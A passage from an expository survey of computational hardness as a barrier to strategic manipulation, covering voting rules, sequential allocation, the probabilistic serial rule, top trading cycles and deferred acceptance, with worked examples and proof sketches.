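Bartholdi and colleagues anticipated the objection that real voters never know all the other votes. They replied that anyone trying to protect an election should make the most conservative assumptions. They admitted that their theorem covers only the worst case, and that real elections might be small enough, or preferences regular enough, to make manipulation easy. They would have preferred a guarantee, like the one sought in cryptography, that abuse is dependably hard, but they thought complexity theory could not yet provide one.

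They also pointed out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too. That is a fair comparison between the theorems, but a defence has to meet a higher standard. Although one manipulable election is enough to show that a rule is not strategyproof, hardness in one election does not protect the others.

Premise 4 is doubtful for a different reason. *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability* notes that an agent who cannot find her best lie might still submit her best guess at it, or an arbitrary report. The designer would then get false reports that don't even benefit the agents who make them.

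Researchers still use the argument from hardness. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) proved that, under Borda scoring, it is NP-hard to choose which test datasets to train an AI model on so that it tops a leaderboard within a given budget. They too warn that this is a worst-case result.

### The harm that manipulation does

Conitzer and Walsh describe two harms of manipulation besides unequal influence and wasted effort. The first is that voters can end up in a bad equilibrium. Suppose most people like a third candidate but expect her to lose, so they vote for one of the two front-runners. She then loses, even though she might have won under almost any rule if everyone had voted honestly. This can happen even if everybody knows that she is popular, as long as they don't know that everybody else knows it.

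Manipulation also stops ballots from showing what people want. Nobody learns how popular the third candidate was, which makes it harder to find good candidates for the next election. Similarly, in course allocation, if students list the courses they expect to get instead of the ones they want, a university cannot tell from the forms which courses to expand.

Conitzer and Walsh acknowledge that some theorists believe supporters of democracy should not worry about manipulation. For example, when voters switch from a hopeless candidate to a front-runner, the result may be the same as in an honest vote with a runoff.

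Hardness also has to stop everyone from manipulating if its benefits are to be shared. If it stops ordinary participants but not those with good software, it could make influence even more unequal. In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, Conitzer and Sandholm expected manipulation to become a bigger problem when software agents vote on people's behalf. An expert needs to write a strategic voting program only once, and copies can then represent people who would never have worked out a strategy themselves. That would make influence more equal again, but reports less honest.

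### The revelation principle

The revelation principle gives economists a general reason to doubt that manipulable mechanisms are worth having. Under this principle, if a mechanism leads to good outcomes when agents act strategically, another mechanism leads to the same outcomes when agents report their preferences truthfully, and gives them no incentive to lie.

The proof adds a proxy for each agent to the original mechanism. The agent tells the proxy her preferences, and the proxy plays the strategy she would have played herself. She has no reason to lie to the proxy, because it already plays her best strategy when she tells the truth. This construction gives a strategyproof mechanism only if the original gives each agent a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Otherwise, honesty may be best only on average, given what an agent believes about the others.

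Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) objected in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* that the principle's argument assumes unlimited computing power. If agents can't find their best strategies, proxies that find them for them will change the outcome. The designer would also have to do the computation that was too hard for the agents.

They supported this with an example, which Othman and Sandholm retell as a story about choosing a team. A company needs a team of k people from its staff, some of whom are friends. The manager gets a utility of 1 if no two members of the team are friends. She may also want one particular team, which would give her another 3. The director of human resources gets 2 if the team includes friends. Only the manager reports anything, either naming a team or saying she has no preference. The designer wants the highest total utility and cannot use payments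 or lotteries.

The best truthful mechanism gives the manager any team she names. If she has no preference, it finds her a team in which no two people are friends, if one exists. It has to do this because she would otherwise lie by naming such a team. But finding k people for such a team is NP-hard. It is the earlier problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends, with friends and non-friends swapped.

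The alternative mechanism also gives the manager any team she names, but if she has no preference, it picks a team that includes friends, which is easy to find. A manager without a preference can now gain by naming a team with no friends in it, but she has to find one first. If such a team exists, the possible results for her are:

| Mechanism | Team chosen | Manager | Director | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
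| Best truthful mechanism | No friends | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternative, if she finds the lie | No friends | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternative, if she fails to find it | Includes friends | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The alternative is never worse than the best truthful mechanism, and it is better whenever the manager fails. Conitzer points out in his doctoral thesis that the comparison is even more favourable in practice, because the designer may be unable to run the best truthful mechanism and have to settle for a worse one. The example does not rely on premise 4 either, because the total is still 2 if the manager guesses a team that turns out to include friends.

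Othman and Sandholm then showed that such examples are rare. They looked for mechanisms that match the best truthful mechanism when everyone lies optimally and do strictly better whenever someone fails to lie optimally. In the team example, only a manager with no preference can gain by lying. They proved that no mechanism can do strictly better after every such failure if some agent could have either of two sets of preferences that call for different lies leading to different outcomes.

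To see why, suppose an agent with preferences B mistakenly tells the lie that suits A. The designer's objective must rise, but the agent gains nothing from her mistake, so the rest of the objective, such as the other agents' welfare, must be higher under A's lie than under B's. If an agent with preferences A mistakenly tells the lie that suits B, the same reasoning shows that the rest of the objective must be higher under B's lie than under A's, which contradicts the first conclusion.

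Sequential allocation fails this test. In the four-item example, agent 1's best lie is to take c first. If she instead valued d at 5, a at 4, c at 2 and b at 1, she would get d and b, worth 6, by choosing honestly, but a and d, worth 9, by taking a first. She could get either lie wrong, and at least one of those mistakes leaves the designer no better off.

Othman and Sandholm find their result less discouraging for voting, where the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves no acceptable truthful rule to compare with. Allocation does have truthful mechanisms, such as serial dictatorships with quotas. A designer who rejects these as unfair might prefer a manipulable mechanism, but she would have to show that it remains fairer when agents try to manipulate it and sometimes fail.

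### Adding hardness on purpose

A designer who wants hardness can try to add it to a rule that lacks it. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed starting an election with an elimination pre-round. Officials pair off the candidates, and from each pair, the candidate whom more voters prefer advances. The original rule then chooses among the survivors, using the same ballots. How hard the combined rule is to manipulate depends on when voters learn the pairings.

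If officials publish the pairings before the vote, manipulation becomes NP-hard under plurality, Borda and maximin. Without a pre-round, the greedy algorithm can solve the manipulation problem for all three rules. The proof again uses pairs of candidates, with one candidate standing for a variable being true and the other for it being false. The manipulator's ballot decides which member of each pair survives, and her target wins only if the survivors' truth values satisfy the formula.

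If officials draw the pairings at random after the vote, manipulation is #P-hard. Problems in #P ask how many solutions there are, which is at least as hard as asking whether there are any. The manipulator must decide whether some ballot gives her target at least a certain chance of winning, and working out that chance can mean counting huge numbers of possible pairings. But in the elections that Conitzer and Sandholm use for the proof, her ballot cannot change that chance. The theorem therefore shows that the chance is hard to calculate exactly, but not that a useful lie is hard to find.

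The third possibility is to alternate between announcing random pairings and asking voters about particular pairs. Manipulation is then PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The manipulator is in effect playing a game against chance, because each of her answers has to allow for all the pairings still to come. This version needs an elaborate procedure for collecting votes, but the hardness carries over to any broader family of procedures that includes it.

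Adding a pre-round, which pairs off the candidates and eliminates the loser of each pair, can make a voting rule computationally hard to manipulate while preserving some of its good properties. For example, if the original rule always elects a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, the new rule does too. But the draw can influence who wins, because a strong candidate may be eliminated early by an unlucky pairing.

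Hybrid rules combine existing rules in other ways. Elkind and Lipmaa showed in *Hybrid Voting Protocols and Hardness of Manipulation* that many hybrids are NP-hard to manipulate, including some made entirely from rules that are easy to manipulate. Conitzer and Walsh describe one hybrid that holds two rounds of Borda, eliminating the lowest scorer each time, and then applies Copeland's rule. Another treats the candidates' names as numbers and uses the remainders after division to choose the voting rule. Such hybrids are often hard to manipulate too, even though the candidates' names are unrelated to voters' preferences. NP-hardness therefore seems easy to add, and adding it does not make a rule better at choosing winners.

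### Ties, coalitions and weights

Hardness can also depend on details that seem minor. Conitzer and Sandholm note that second-order Copeland is NP-hard to manipulate only because of how it breaks ties. With a simpler tie-breaking rule, the greedy algorithm works and manipulation is easy, even though both versions elect the same candidate whenever one candidate has the highest Copeland score outright.

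Conitzer and Walsh give several other examples. When a group of voters with different weights wants to make one of three candidates the sole winner under Copeland's rule, the manipulation problem is NP-hard if a drawn contest earns a candidate 0 points, but solvable in polynomial time if a draw earns any other score. If the group only needs its candidate to tie for first place, the problem is easy when a draw earns 1 point and NP-hard otherwise. Manipulating Borda is easy for one voter if officials break ties by choosing a tied candidate at random, but NP-hard if they draw a random ballot and elect the tied candidate it ranks highest.

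Ties are arguably where protection matters, because a single voter can change the result only when an election is close. But a designer who relies on NP-hardness then has to choose the tie-breaking rule as carefully as the voting rule. The single transferable vote avoids this problem because its hardness proof uses elections in which no ties ever occur.

The number of manipulators also matters. One voter can manipulate Borda with the greedy algorithm, but it is NP-hard for two voters to work out a joint manipulation. If votes carry different weights, as in shareholder meetings, a coalition can face an NP-hard problem with only three candidates. Under the veto rule, for example, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the least weight against it wins. A coalition that wants candidate a to beat b and c may have to split its voting weight almost equally between b and c.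 Dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, though a standard method does it quickly when the numbers are small.

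## How hard is it to manipulate sequential allocation?

Finding the best false report in sequential allocation is NP-hard when there are many agents. Researchers showed this in 2016, two years after a published paper claimed a fast method for any number of agents. That claim was correct for one opponent but not for several. Unless stated otherwise, a single manipulator or coalition in these results knows the other agents' rankings, and those agents report honestly.

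### Two agents taking turns

In *A Class of Sequential Games*, Kohler and Chandrasekaran (1971) studied two players who take turns choosing objects from a collection. One application is the draft of professional football players. Aziz and colleagues credit them with the first polynomial-time method for finding an agent's best manipulation in this setting.

Kohler and Chandrasekaran also solved the game in which both agents plan ahead, by working backwards from the last turn. The agent with the last turn gets the item her opponent likes least. The agent with the turn before that gets the item her own opponent likes least among the rest, and so on. In the earlier example with the sequence A, B, A, this gives x to A, then z to B, then y to A. A gets the same two items by lying to an honest B. Flammini and Gilbert cite a 2013 proof that computing an equilibrium of this kind is PSPACE-hard with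 more than two agents.

### Can the manipulator get a particular bundle?

In 2011 Bouveret and Lang, in *A General Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods*, considered a simpler question than finding the best report, which is whether the manipulator can obtain a given set of items, S. Against one opponent, the answer comes from counting. Let $t(s)$ be the number of turns the manipulator has among the first s turns, and let $B_s$ be the opponent's s favourite items. The manipulator can get all of S if and only if

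$$|S \cap B_s| \le t(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose $B_s$ contains more than $t(s)$ items from S, and therefore fewer than $s - t(s)$ other items. The opponent has $s - t(s)$ of the first $s$ turns and spends them all on items in $B_s$, so he must take at least one item from S. If the condition holds, the manipulator can get S by taking its items in the opponent's order of preference.

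When there were several opponents, Bouveret and Lang replaced them with one imaginary opponent, whose ranking they constructed for the particular set S, and then applied the same test. Checking one set therefore takes polynomial time, however many agents there are. But checking every set may not be feasible, because an agent with 20 turns and 60 items to choose from has about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> possible sets.

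### The best bundle against one opponent

In 2014 Bouveret and Lang showed how to avoid this search against one opponent, for any picking sequence. The manipulator goes down her own ranking and keeps each item if she can obtain it together with the items she has already kept. She stops when she has kept one item for each of her turns.

In one of their examples, A and B alternate over twelve items, starting with A. If we number the items in A's order of preference, B ranks them 3, 2, 6, 5, 4, 10, 8, 11, 1, 9, 7, 12. If A picks honestly, she gets items 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The algorithm keeps 1 and 2 but rejects 3, because 2 and 3 are B's two favourites and A has only one of the first two turns. It then keeps 4 and 5, rejects 6, and keeps 7 and 8. A can get these six items by picking them in the order 2, 5, 4, 8, 1, 7. She can leave item 1, her favourite, until her fifth turn because B ranks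 it ninth. Honest picking would have given her item 9 instead of item 5.

An exchange property ensures that the algorithm never has to reconsider an item. Suppose A can obtain either of two bundles, P and Q, and let i be her favourite among the items that are in only one of them. Suppose i is in Q, and let j be B's favourite among the items that are in P but not in Q. Then A can also obtain P with i in place of j, which she prefers to P.

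This follows from the counting condition. If B prefers j to i, the exchange gives A an item that B wants less, so the counts on the left-hand side never rise. If B prefers i to j, then until $B_s$ includes j, every item of the new bundle in $B_s$ is also in Q, which A can obtain. Once $B_s$ includes j, it also includes i, so the count is the same as for P.

Now suppose the best bundle for A were better than the one the algorithm finds. Consider A's favourite among the items that are in only one of the two bundles. It must be in the algorithm's bundle, because the algorithm would have kept it if it were in the best bundle. By the exchange property, A could then improve the best bundle by adding that item, which is a contradiction.

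This proof uses only A's ranking, so against one opponent, the same bundle is best for every additive utility function that fits that ranking. A doesn't need to work out how much she values each item.

### Where the step to several opponents failed

Bouveret and Lang believed that their method worked for any number of opponents. Their earlier test had turned several opponents into one, so they wrote that they could consider two agents "without loss of generality". They concluded that manipulation was always easy for a single agent, and acknowledged that this could be an argument against picking sequences.

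The mistake was to let the imaginary opponent's ranking depend on the bundle being tested. This is harmless when testing one fixed bundle, but the algorithm compares many bundles, and the exchange property requires the opponent's ranking to be the same for all of them.

The earlier four-item example, with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, is the counterexample that Aziz and colleagues published. The algorithm keeps a, finds that agent 1 cannot also get b or c, and returns {a, d}, the bundle she gets by reporting truthfully. It misses the better bundle {b, c}. If the exchange property held, she could replace either b or c in that bundle with a, but she can obtain neither {a, c} nor {a, b}.

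No single opponent could behave as agents 2 and 3 do together. If one opponent had both middle turns, he would take two of the three items left after agent 1's first pick, so she would always end up with the item he likes least of the four. Every bundle she could obtain would therefore contain that item. Against agents 2 and 3, she can obtain either {a, d} or {b, c}, which have no item in common.

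Bouveret and Lang were among the authors of the correction. By then several other papers had cited the original claim.

### Turning a formula into a picking sequence

The counterexample showed only that one algorithm failed. Aziz and colleagues then proved that the best-response problem with a target value T is NP-complete. They reduced 3-SAT to it, using a version in which every literal (a variable or its negation) appears in exactly two clauses. Besides the manipulator, agent 1, there are two agents for each literal, one for each clause containing it. The picking sequence has three parts.

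Each variable has a choice round, in which agent 1 has four turns. She uses the first two to take either a pair of items that stands for "true" or a pair that stands for "false". She can't put this off, because the other agents take whatever she leaves, and the items in each round are worth far more to her than those in later rounds. If she takes one item from each pair instead, the others pick differently, and her last two turns get her two middling items rather than a good one and a poor one. Aziz and colleagues set the values so that the two middling items are worth less in total, and she can never make up the loss.

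In the clause rounds, each clause has three items, one of which agent 1 badly wants. The agents for the clause's three literals take one turn each. If a literal is true, its agent still wants an item left over from the choice round and takes it. If the literal is false, that item is already gone, so the agent takes a clause item. These agents all rank agent 1's item last among the three, so she loses it only if all three literals are false.

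In the collection round, agent 1 has one turn for each clause and takes the clause items she wants, if they are still there. T is the total value she gets when none is missing. If even one clause is false, she has to take something worth much less and falls short of T.

Suppose one clause is "not p or q or not r", and agent 1 has made p true and q and r false. The agents for "not p" and "q" each take a clause item, but the agent for "not r" takes a leftover item, so the item that agent 1 wants remains. If she had made r true as well, the agent for "not r" would have taken that item. A report that reaches T therefore gives a solution to the formula, and vice versa.

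### Three questions about lying

A manipulator may not need the best lie, since any profitable lie will do. She may also be unsure exactly how much she values each item. There are therefore three different problems, and Aziz and colleagues settled how hard each of them is:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find the report that gives the highest utility | NP-hard |
| Decide whether any report beats honesty, given the agent's utilities | NP-complete |
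| Find a report that beats honesty for every additive utility function that fits the agent's ranking, if there is one | Polynomial time |

A method for solving the first problem would also solve the second, because the agent could compare her best report with the honest one. The reverse is not obvious, so the second problem needed its own proof. Aziz and colleagues designed the construction so that the honest report sets every variable to true, and they used formulas in which that assignment satisfies all but one clause. Agent 1 can then do better than the honest report only by satisfying the whole formula.

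To get such formulas, they added a new variable to each clause of an ordinary formula, so that clause $c_i$ became "$c_i$ or $d_i$". They then added the clause "not $d_n$", where n is the number of clauses in the original formula, and the clauses "not $d_i$ or $d_{i+1}$" for every i below n. The clause "not $d_n$" forces $d_n$ to be false, which forces $d_{n-1}$ to be false, and so on down to $d_1$, so the original clauses must all be satisfied. But if every variable is true, only "not $d_n$" fails. They also added a clause that is always true, so that each literal appears exactly twice.

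The second result shows that, in the worst case, it is hard even to tell whether a profitable lie exists. This matters for the argument that hardness protects a mechanism, because if only the best lie were hard to find, an agent could settle for a slightly worse one.

The third problem is about lies that are better however the agent values the items. This is the case if she could turn her honest bundle into the new one by exchanging items for ones she ranks higher. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, three agents divide seven items with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. Their rankings are:

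- Agent 1: a, b, c, d, e, f, g
- Agent 2: b, a, e, c, d, f, g
- Agent 3: b, c, d, a, e, g, f

If agent 1 is honest, she gets a, d and f. If she takes c first, agent 2 takes b and agent 3 takes d. Item a is still available on her second turn, and she ends up with a, c and f. She prefers c to d, so she is better off, whatever her exact values are.

To find a lie that is better for every utility function, the manipulator goes down her ranking as in the two-agent algorithm, keeping each item she can obtain along with those already kept. She stops as soon as the kept items beat her honest bundle lexicographically, meaning that her favourite among the items in only one of the two sets is a kept item. She then ranks the kept items first, in an order that secures them, and the others honestly below. Aziz and colleagues proved that this finds such a lie whenever one exists. None exists if honesty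 already gives her the lexicographically best bundle she can obtain.

The hardness of the second problem therefore protects a mechanism only against lies that involve a trade-off, like the one in the four-item example. When an agent can gain without giving up anything better, she can find a profitable lie quickly, although perhaps not the best one.

### Utilities that make the best lie easy to find

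With several opponents, finding the best report is still easy for two extreme kinds of utility function.

Under lexicographic utilities, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1, the manipulator values each item more than all lower-ranked items combined. She can therefore find the best set she can obtain by going down her ranking and keeping each item she can obtain together with those already kept, as she would against one opponent. This requires one test per item, and each test takes polynomial time.

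Under binary utilities, each item has one of two values to the manipulator, so it is either good or bad. The picking sequence fixes how many items she gets, so she only needs to maximize the number of good ones. Aziz and colleagues showed that, on each turn, she should work out what the others would pick if she took no more turns, and take the good item that they would pick first. She loses nothing by taking that item first, since all good items are equally valuable to her. Suppose agent 1 in the four-item example considered only b and c good. Without her, agent 2 would take c straight away, and nobody would take b before her second turn. She therefore gets both if she takes c first, but loses c if she takes b first.

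Most utility functions fall between these extremes. The manipulator then has to decide whether a valuable item is worth the lesser items she would lose by taking it, and neither method can handle this trade-off.

### Coalitions and items that go together

Groups of agents can sometimes gain when none of their members could gain alone. Here is an example from Bouveret and Lang, with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3:

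- Agent 1: a, b, e, d, c, f
- Agent 2: a, c, e, b, d, f
- Agent 3: b, c, d, a, e, f

If everyone is honest, agent 1 gets {a, e} and agent 2 gets {c, d}. Neither can do better by lying alone. But if agent 1 takes b first and agent 2 leaves a for her, agent 1 gets {a, b} and agent 2 gets {c, e}, so both gain. Agent 1 has to trust agent 2, who could take a instead and leave her with {b, e}, which is worse for her than {a, e}.

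Unlike voters, members of a coalition can trade items with each other after the allocation. Bouveret and Lang proved that deciding whether a coalition can make some members better off and none worse off is NP-complete, with or without trading, even for two manipulators with additive utilities. Like the earlier result on the veto rule, the proofs use the problem of splitting numbers into two equal sums, so they rely on utilities with many digits. Bouveret and Lang note that the hardness without trading has little to do with picking sequences, since finding an exchange of items that benefits two people is already hard.

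If a coalition's members can pay one another as well as trade, they can act as one agent that values each item as much as the member who values it most, and use money to compensate the others. Bouveret and Lang concluded that this case was easy, but their proof relied on the mistaken claim about several opponents. The proof still works if only one agent is outside the coalition. In general the problem is NP-hard, because it includes the case of a single manipulator, which is already NP-hard.

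Non-additive preferences can make manipulation hard even for one agent against one opponent. Bouveret and Lang considered a manipulator who finds each bundle either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, according to a logical formula such as "item a, or both b and c". They proved that deciding whether she can get a satisfactory bundle is NP-complete even when the two agents alternate picks. In the proof, each variable has two items, one for "true" and one for "false". The opponent ranks the items pair by pair, so when the manipulator takes one item from a pair, he takes the other. Her picks therefore set the variables one at a time, and she is satisfied only if they make a given formula true. The hardness comes from her complicated preferences, since the opponent's behaviour is trivial to predict.

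### What the hardness depends on

The 3-SAT construction is large. Each variable adds four agents and 18 items, and each clause adds three more items. In the version that Aziz and colleagues used, a formula with 30 variables has 40 clauses, which makes 121 agents and 660 items. But there are about a billion ways to set 30 variables, and a computer that tested a billion a second could try them all in about a second. Other instances of that size may be harder, but the proof doesn't show that they are.

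This construction also requires the two middling items together to be worth slightly less than the good and the poor item together, and each round's items to be worth much more than those in later rounds. But hardness doesn't require such fine tuning. Flammini and Gilbert showed that the problem is NP-hard even if the manipulator's items have only four different values, though it is easy with two.

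The proof uses the earlier problem of finding k mutual friends. The items are worth 4, 3, 2 or 1, and a manipulator who picks honestly gets the highest value she could hope for on every turn except possibly the last. On that turn she gets an item worth 2 if her earlier picks correspond to such a group of friends, and otherwise an item worth 1. For k = 10, her total is either 177 or 176, so a manipulator who can't solve the hard problem loses less than 1% of her utility.

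The difficulty depends mainly on the number of agents. Aziz and colleagues' proof uses more agents as the formula grows, and they left open whether the problem is hard for three agents or any other fixed number. In 2019, Xiao and Ling (*Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation*) and Flammini and Gilbert independently showed that for any fixed number of agents, a manipulator with any additive utilities can find the best report in polynomial time.

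## Are other allocation and matching mechanisms hard to manipulate?

Some other mechanisms are also NP-hard to manipulate, including the probabilistic serial rule and top trading cycles when agents own several items. But under deferred acceptance, a profitable lie is often easy to compute. Unless stated otherwise, these results assume that one manipulator knows everyone else's reports.

### The probabilistic serial rule

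The probabilistic serial rule treats each item as one unit of probability. All agents start eating their favourite items at the same time and at the same speed. When an item runs out, each agent who was eating it moves on to her favourite remaining item. An agent's chance of receiving an item is the share of it she ate.

*Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three agents and three items. Agent 1 ranks the items a, b, c and values them at 7, 6 and 0. Agent 2 ranks them b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a.

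If everyone is honest, agents 2 and 3 finish b after half a unit of time, when agent 1 has eaten half of a. Agent 2 then joins her, and they finish a together a quarter of a unit later. All three eat what is left of c. If agent 1 claims to like b best, all three start on b and finish it after a third of a unit. Agents 1 and 2 then share a equally. The results for agent 1 are:

| Agent 1's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Expected value |
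|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 5.25 |
| b, a, c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5.5 |

She gives up a quarter of a to get a third of b. Since c is worth nothing to her, the lie helps her only if b is worth more than three quarters as much to her as a. If b were worth 5 instead of 6, the lie would lower her expected value to about 5.17.

A lie can give an agent a lottery that is better for every utility function that fits her ranking, but only when there are more items than agents. In another of the paper's examples, agent 1 ranks six items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and agent 2 ranks them 3, 6, 4, 5, 1, 2. If agent 1 is honest, she gets items 1 and 2 for certain and a 50% chance of each of items 4 and 5. If she reports 3, 1, 4, 2 as her top four, she still gets items 1 and 2 for certain, because agent 2 ranks them last, and she keeps her 50% chance of item 4, but she now has a 50%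 chance of item 3 instead of item 5.

### How hard it is to find a better lottery

Aziz and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find the report with the highest expected utility, or even to decide whether any report gives higher expected utility than the truthful one. They reduced from the version of 3-SAT in which every literal appears in exactly two clauses, as in the proof for sequential allocation.

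The manipulator again has one choice round for each variable. In each round she eats two items, one for "true" and one for "false", and chooses which to eat first. Two other agents are eating each item. She helps eat the first item for a third of a unit of time and the second for only a ninth, so the agents who shared her first item finish a ninth of a unit ahead of those who shared her second.

At the end, the manipulator eats a prize item while three agents for each clause eat three clause items before joining her. Each of these agents is ahead of schedule exactly when its literal is false. If all three literals are false, the agents reach the prize after 24/27 of a unit. If at least one is true, they need at least 25/27. The manipulator reaches her target only if no group arrives early, which means her choices satisfy every clause.

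The construction is even larger than the one for sequential allocation. It needs 18 linked copies of the formula to keep the manipulator synchronized with the other agents, so 30 variables require 2,178 agents. As long as the manipulator makes some choice in each round, she gets at least 24/27 of the prize. She therefore loses at most a ninth of one item if she fails to solve the formula, and the items in the early rounds are worth exponentially more to her.

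The problem is easy if the manipulator compares lotteries lexicographically, caring first about her chance of getting her favourite item, then about her chance of getting the next, and so on. The algorithm goes down her true ranking and inserts each item into her report at the position that gives her the largest share of it without reducing her share of any item she likes better. With n agents and m items, this takes O(nm³) time. In the three-item example, though, the lexicographic best response is to be honest, so this algorithm would miss the lie that raises agent 1's expected value.

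The best manipulation is also easy to compute when there are only two agents. The rule gives them the same shares they would get if each item were cut in half and they took turns picking halves. The manipulator can therefore use the method for sequential allocation with one opponent, and the same report is best for any utilities that fit her ranking.

The paper contrasts its NP-hardness result with Bouveret and Lang's claim that sequential allocation is always easy for one agent to manipulate. That claim is mistaken, so the contrast no longer holds. The result for two agents is still valid because it needs Bouveret and Lang's method only against one opponent.

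### How often agents could gain

Opportunities to lie profitably can be common even when manipulation is computationally hard. In simulations, Aziz and colleagues found that the share of preference profiles in which at least one agent could gain grew as the number of items rose relative to the number of agents, up to about 99%. Manipulation lowered total welfare more often than it raised it, though the overall effect was small. The 99% figure does not measure how many agents could gain, how much, or how long an ordinary search would take to find a profitable lie. The gain in the three-item example is about 5%, and the rule's incentive ratio limits how large such gains can be.

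The manipulator's problem changes if the others lie too. *Strategic aspects of the probabilistic serial rule for the allocation of goods* (2014) shows that agents who keep switching to their best responses can cycle through the same reports without settling. There is always an equilibrium, a set of reports that no agent can improve on by changing only her own, but it can be hard to compute. *Equilibria Under the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015) suggests that this difficulty may discourage strategic behaviour. That seems a weak deterrent, since an agent can tell a profitable lie without computing an equilibrium.

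### Trading cycles with several items each

Top trading cycles is strategyproof when every agent owns one item, but not when agents own several. Suppose agent 1 owns c and d, agent 2 owns a, and agent 3 owns b. Agent 1 ranks the items a, b, c, d. Agent 2 wants c most but would also accept d for a, while agent 3 will give up b only for c. If agent 1 is honest, she trades c for a and has nothing left that agent 3 wants, so she ends up with a and d. If she claims to want b most, she trades c for b and then d for a, so she ends up with both a and b.

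Phan and Purcell (2018), in *On the parameterized complexity of manipulating Top Trading Cycles*, cite a proof by Fujita and colleagues that deciding whether an agent can profit by lying under Top Trading Cycles is NP-complete. This holds even for lexicographic preferences, which make the best lie easy to find under sequential allocation and the probabilistic serial rule. The problem is hard partly because an agent may need to acquire an item she doesn't want. In one of Phan and Purcell's examples, an agent takes such an item to stop two others from trading with each other, which leaves a second item available for her.

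In the proof by Fujita and colleagues, the manipulator owns more and more items as the market grows. Phan and Purcell showed that if she owns k of the n items, she can find a lie in roughly n<sup>k</sup> steps. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but slow unless k is small. They also proved that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to k, which is strong evidence that the exponent must grow with k.

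### Deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance produces a stable matching through a series of proposals. In the version where doctors propose, each doctor applies to her favourite hospital. Each hospital keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. A hospital can later drop a doctor if someone better applies. The process ends when every doctor either has a place or has no hospitals left to apply to.

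Doctors who propose cannot gain by lying, but hospitals can. Here is an example adapted from Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Manipulation and gender neutrality in stable marriage procedures*, with three hospitals that have one post each:

| Doctor | Ranking | Hospital | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | B, A, C | B | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C | 1, 2, 3 |

If everyone is honest, doctors 1 and 3 apply to hospital A, which keeps doctor 1. Doctor 2 goes to hospital B, and doctor 3 ends up at C. If A instead reports the ranking 2, 3, 1, it rejects doctor 1 instead of doctor 3. Doctor 1 then applies to B, which prefers doctor 1 and drops doctor 2. Doctor 2 then applies to A, so A gets its favourite.

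Such lies are easy to compute because the mechanism uses a hospital's ranking only to compare the doctors who apply to it. If hospitals can declare doctors unacceptable, a hospital with one post needs to consider only truncated lists, which cut off the bottom of its true ranking. With n doctors, it can simulate the mechanism for each of the n truncated lists instead of for all n! rankings.

Many markets require complete lists, which rules out truncation but still allows reordering. *Gale-Shapley Stable Marriage Problem Revisited* (Teo, Sethuraman and Tan, 2001) gives a polynomial-time method for manipulating by reordering when men propose and one woman lies. Reordering does not always get her the best partner she could have in any stable matching, and in simulations she seldom gained at all. Women as a group can do better by truncating. *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (2020)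 cites a 1985 result by Gale and Sotomayor that if all the women truncate their lists suitably, each gets her partner from the stable matching that is best for women.

### Colleges with several places

A college with several places has more ways to lie. In *On the Susceptibility of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, Aziz, Seedig and von Wedel (2015) showed that when students propose and colleges must rank every student, a college can find a profitable lie in polynomial time, if there is one. The key step is proving that if any lie helps, so does one that replaces only one of the students the college would get by ranking honestly. The college can therefore treat each of its places as a separate college with one place and apply the method of Teo and colleagues to each.

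When colleges propose, a college can gain only by withholding offers from some of the students it would otherwise get. A college with q places can test every relevant set of students in at most 2<sup>q−1</sup> − 1 runs of the mechanism. That is 511 runs for ten places but about 537 million for thirty. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the exponential part of the running time depends on the college's capacity but not on the size of the market.

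In these results, a lie counts as profitable only if the college could turn its honest intake into the new one by exchanging students for others it ranks higher. The theorems don't cover trade-offs, such as a college giving up its second and third choices to get its first and fourth. In sequential allocation, too, lies without trade-offs are easy to find, and the problem becomes hard when trade-offs are allowed.

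Aziz and colleagues also simulated markets with 100 to 200 students and 15 to 30 colleges. Some had completely random preferences, and in others preferences clustered around a few reference rankings. These are the averages over all the settings they tried:

| Version | Markets where at least one college could gain | Range across settings | Colleges that could gain in those markets |
|---|---|---|---|
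| Students propose | 36.5% | 5.7% to 81.2% | 16.6% |
| Colleges propose | 69.9% | 13.6% to 100% | 9.1% |

These figures are consistent with the slim chances that Teo and colleagues found. Even if each participant can rarely profit by lying, a market with dozens of them will often contain someone who can.

### A stable mechanism designed to be hard

Since no stable mechanism is strategyproof for both sides, Pini and colleagues looked for one that is hard to manipulate. They first showed that no stable mechanism is hard to manipulate for every set of preferences. In the example with three hospitals, A's lie leaves only one stable matching, so A gets its favourite doctor whichever stable mechanism the designer uses. They also described a family of such cases and a quick way to recognize them.

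They then built an artificial mechanism that is NP-hard to manipulate. It treats most of the women's rankings as a description of a network and one woman's ranking as a route through it. If her route follows the network's links and visits every point exactly once, the mechanism selects the stable matching best for the women. Otherwise, it selects the one best for the men. Checking a route is easy, so the mechanism runs quickly, but finding a route that meets these conditions is NP-hard. Like the hybrid voting rules that use candidates' names, this mechanism is hard to manipulate for reasons unrelated to making good matches.

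Their second mechanism is more natural. It also chooses between the best stable matching for men and the best for women, but it gives priority to the wishes of the most popular people:

1. Use the single transferable vote to rank the men by popularity, with the women's rankings as ballots, and rank the women in the same way.
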